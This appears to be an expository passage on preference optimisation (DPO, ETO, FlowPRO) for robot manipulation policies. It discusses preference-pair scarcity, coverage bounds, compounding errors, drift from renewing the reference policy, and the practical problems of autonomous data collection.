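A preference pair needs one success and one failure, so pairs are scarce when a policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds. For a 95% chance of getting a pair, a robot needs 6 attempts at a task it completes half the time, but 99 at a task it completes 3% of the time. At two minutes per attempt, that is 12 minutes compared with more than three hours. In PGPG, a policy with a 3.3% success rate on the task with two moka pots produced no successes in 20 attempts.

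As the policy improves, it produces fewer failures to use in preference pairs. A policy that succeeds half the time fails about once every four minutes of robot time, while one that succeeds 97% of the time fails about once every 67 minutes.

An average success rate can hide the shortage. A policy that always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the other half averages 50%, but no task produces a pair. A shortage of failures can't explain every plateau, though, because GRAPE's gains shrank after one round while its policy was still failing more than half the time.

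Graded scores can rank attempts that all failed. SPIRAL, a system from Luo and colleagues, learns corrections to the actions of a frozen VLA. On a crumpled-garment task, three rounds raised its successes from 4 to 8 out of 12 when the reward measured progress through the task's stages. With a reward for success alone, successes fell from 4 to 2. Twelve attempts are too few to show how large the benefit is. Graded scores need a better labeller, because telling a bad failure from a slightly better one is harder than recognising a success.

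Demonstrations can supply the missing successes, as in ETO, but a person has to record them. For a policy that rarely fails, developers can choose harder starting positions or new objects, but someone has to find and set up those situations.

### Why DPO needs broader coverage than online training

Even a large supply of pairs can leave out behaviour that matters. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analysed how much data DPO needs compared with online reinforcement learning, which samples new behaviour from the policy during training. (They are a different group from Song, Yin and colleagues, who developed ETO.) They measure coverage by how much more probable another policy can make a behaviour than the reference does:

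$$\max_{s,a}\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\le C$$

Global coverage means that no policy that training could produce makes any behaviour more than $C$ times as likely as the reference policy does. This is guaranteed if the reference gives every possible behaviour a probability of at least $1/C$. Local coverage requires the same bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

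Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on behaviour that the reference produces. For DPO, this is the error of the implicit reward. The shortfall from the best policy is then at most proportional to

$$C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\text{ for DPO},\qquad C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\text{ for online reinforcement learning}$$

The local constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller. DPO has no guarantee if global coverage fails.

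A small error in the implicit rewards can cause this. Suppose the reference policy grasps the mug by the rim or the handle and never sweeps it off the table. After DPO with $\beta=0.1$, the implicit rewards of both grasps are 0.01 too low. Each grasp then has only $e^{-0.1}$, about 90.5%, of the probability it should have. The missing 9.5% could all go to sweeping the mug off the table. This would not affect the loss, because the pairs contain no such movement. The collapse of plain DPO in the FlowPRO experiments suggests that such lost probability matters on real robots.

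Online training would detect the problem, because the policy's samples would soon include sweeping and the KL penalty would apply to it. The penalty also limits the total change. The trained policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference, whose own penalty is zero. Its penalty therefore can't exceed its gain in reward. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, the gain is at most $2R$, so

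$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R}{\beta}$$

Developers can enforce such limits by clipping the scores, but DPO's implicit reward has no built-in limit.

This worst-case result proves that a bad policy can fit the data, but it doesn't prove that training will find one. The proofs also don't cover methods such as ETO and FlowPRO, which collect new preference pairs in each round, and the experiments use only language models. Long robot tasks may be harder to cover. If a policy makes each of 200 actions only 5% more probable, the whole trajectory becomes about 17,000 times as probable, so the constant for whole trajectories can be very large.

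Moving probability to unseen behaviour can also be useful. Song, Swamy and colleagues show that DPO can reach a good action missing from the data if the network relates it correctly to the recorded ones. Suppose each pair compares a grasp that closes 2 cm short of a mug's handle with one that closes 1 cm short, and the closer grasp is always preferred. A network that has learned how these movements are related may make both less probable and closing exactly on the handle more probable. But if the shift continued another centimetre, the gripper would knock the mug over. A fall in both probabilities therefore doesn't prove that training has failed, but it is a reason to test the policy.

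They also propose a remedy called HyPO, which trains on stored pairs with DPO and applies the KL penalty to new, unlabelled samples from the current policy. In a summarisation test with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from the reference from 69 to 49.

A robot could generate similar samples without moving, as NORA-1.5 does, but only for states already in the recordings. Flow-matching policies would also need a substitute for the action probabilities in the penalty.

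### How small errors lead to unfamiliar states

Small errors in imitation compound more when the policy can't recover from them. Suppose an arm trained by imitation has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step and can't recover from one. In a 200-step task, it makes no mistakes in 82% of attempts, but across all attempts it spends an average of 19 steps off course. If it could recover within one step, the average would be 0.2.

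The average rises with task length, reaching about 70 steps off course in a 400-step task without recovery, nearly four times as many. For a task of $T$ steps with a small error rate $\varepsilon$ per step, the expected number of steps off course is roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$ without recovery and $\varepsilon T$ with immediate recovery. Teaching the policy to recover can therefore help more than making its normal movements slightly more accurate.

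Fresh rollouts help because they record the states the current policy reaches, including those just after its mistakes. They don't by themselves show what to do in those states, so D²PO needs its search and FlowPRO needs its operator. They also become outdated as training changes the policy.

Labellers have the same problem. A check for whether the robot has lifted the object is useful when the policy usually misses, but it can't distinguish a stronger policy's careful lifts from those that crush the object. World models can also become unreliable. In Luo and colleagues' PlayWorld, long training inside a learned world model kept increasing the imagined reward while the policy's success on the real robot fell.

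One proposal is to keep the labeller fixed during each update, then test it on current attempts, revise it if necessary and relabel the stored data. In one simulated comparison, a labeller updated this way worked better than a frozen one, but the evidence comes from a single training run. Each revision also needs new judgements from a trusted source, usually a person or extra sensors, so some of the labelling work recurs in every round.

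### Drift from the original policy

ETO and FlowPRO use the policy from the previous round as the new reference. Suppose the reward stays the same and each round reaches its exact solution. After $k$ rounds, the policy is

$$\pi_k(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{k}{\beta}\,r(s,a)\Big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy. This is the same as a single round with $\beta/k$ in place of $\beta$. Every round applies the full penalty, but three rounds together restrain the policy only a third as strongly as one.

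Suppose the arm starts by using the rim and the handle equally often, the labeller's reward is 0.1 higher for the handle than for the rim, and $\beta=0.1$. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the arm uses the handle in 73% of attempts after one round, 95% after three and 99.3% after five. If every round uses the original reference, the ideal policy stays at 73%.

Renewing the reference therefore lets the policy keep improving, but it also lets a small systematic error come to dominate the policy. If the labeller wrongly prefers the rim, the worse grasp becomes more likely at the same rate as the better one did. After five rounds, a set of five attempts has only about a 3% chance of including a handle grasp, so even a corrected labeller would rarely have one to compare with a rim grasp.

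Real training usually stops well before the exact solution, so drift is slower than this. Keeping the original reference policy limits both drift and improvement. FlowPRO instead uses mixed batches to protect the behaviour in its older data.

Developers can also test each new policy before using it. In a simulated study that Luo and colleagues cite, a system called Robo-COP reached 73.8% success when it adopted a new policy only after verifying an improvement, compared with 65.8% when it retrained on a fixed schedule.

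Such tests take a long time on a real robot. Each policy needs about 460 attempts for an improvement in success rate from 80% to 85% to exceed two standard errors. At two minutes per attempt, testing both policies takes more than 30 hours. Strict rules can also reject useful updates. In a constructed pushing task, one cautious rule accepted none, and a less strict rule accepted 31.6% after 2,000 episodes per stage. In separate runs of the full learning loop, accepting every update led to better learning than either rule did.

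### When demonstrations help more than the robot's own data

Mirchandani and colleagues ran the most direct early test of whether robots benefit from collecting their own data. They trained diffusion policies from scratch on five simulated tasks and two real ones (hanging a roll of tape and fitting a nut onto a peg). Their main method was filtered behaviour cloning. They collected data autonomously for more than 100 hours and ran over 10,000 real test attempts.

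Adding the robot's own successes to the training data usually helped, typically by 10 to 20%, but the benefit levelled off as the data grew. On a few tasks it slightly reduced success. Over two to four rounds of collection, performance kept improving on some simulated tasks, levelled off on others and fell on Square, which requires a precise insertion. Adding a few extra demonstrations often helped more than adding ten times that number of autonomous successes.

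On two tasks, the researchers then collected new demonstrations from the starting positions of failed attempts, and these helped more than the same number from random positions. The robot's own successes near starting positions where it had failed were no more useful than its other successes.

Luo and colleagues conclude that a robot needs to find the situations it handles badly and, separately, to get a useful action for them. The robot's own attempts are a good way to find those situations. But they help less than targeted demonstrations when the policy can't yet produce the right action, because the successful attempts mostly repeat what the policy already does well.

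In one example, a robot learned to pick up a cube from data collected by another learned policy. Two collecting policies had each reached full success, and each supplied 200 successful trajectories. The robot trained on one set succeeded in all 30 attempts, while the robot trained on the other succeeded in 16 of 30. The better data came from PLD, a method that lets the policy in training act first and then has a specialist policy take over, so the trajectories included recoveries from awkward positions that the policy in training had reached. Datasets with the same number of successes can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for training, and a person may not need to demonstrate recoveries from the policy's failures if another policy can.

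The 2024 results are weaker evidence about current systems because the study excluded large pretrained models and did not test DPO. Since then, filtered behaviour cloning has produced larger gains with pretrained VLAs, including 29 points over two rounds in VLAW. Preference methods can also use the failed attempts that filtering discards. But changing the loss function does not remove the practical difficulties that the 2024 researchers found when they tried to leave a robot working alone.

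The task can change while data is being collected. A robot hanging an oven mitt on a hook succeeded less and less often across 600 attempts in one day, although its policy stayed the same. Success recovered after the mitt had rested for several hours, which suggests that repeated handling had bent it out of shape. A preference pair made from a morning success and an afternoon failure would therefore partly reflect the mitt's condition rather than the robot's actions. Testing old and new policies in alternation, or pairing only attempts made close together in time, would reduce this error.

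*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that autonomous collection saves people from controlling every attempt, but that they must instead build and maintain the resets, success checks and safety limits. They also need to watch for frozen sensors, failed resets and repeated tasks, or the robot may go on recording useless or mislabelled data.

Resets have to be extremely reliable. About once in every 100 attempts, the mitt got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach. At that rate, a robot has only a 37% chance of completing 100 attempts without human help. The researchers eventually tied a string to the mitt so the robot could pull it back.
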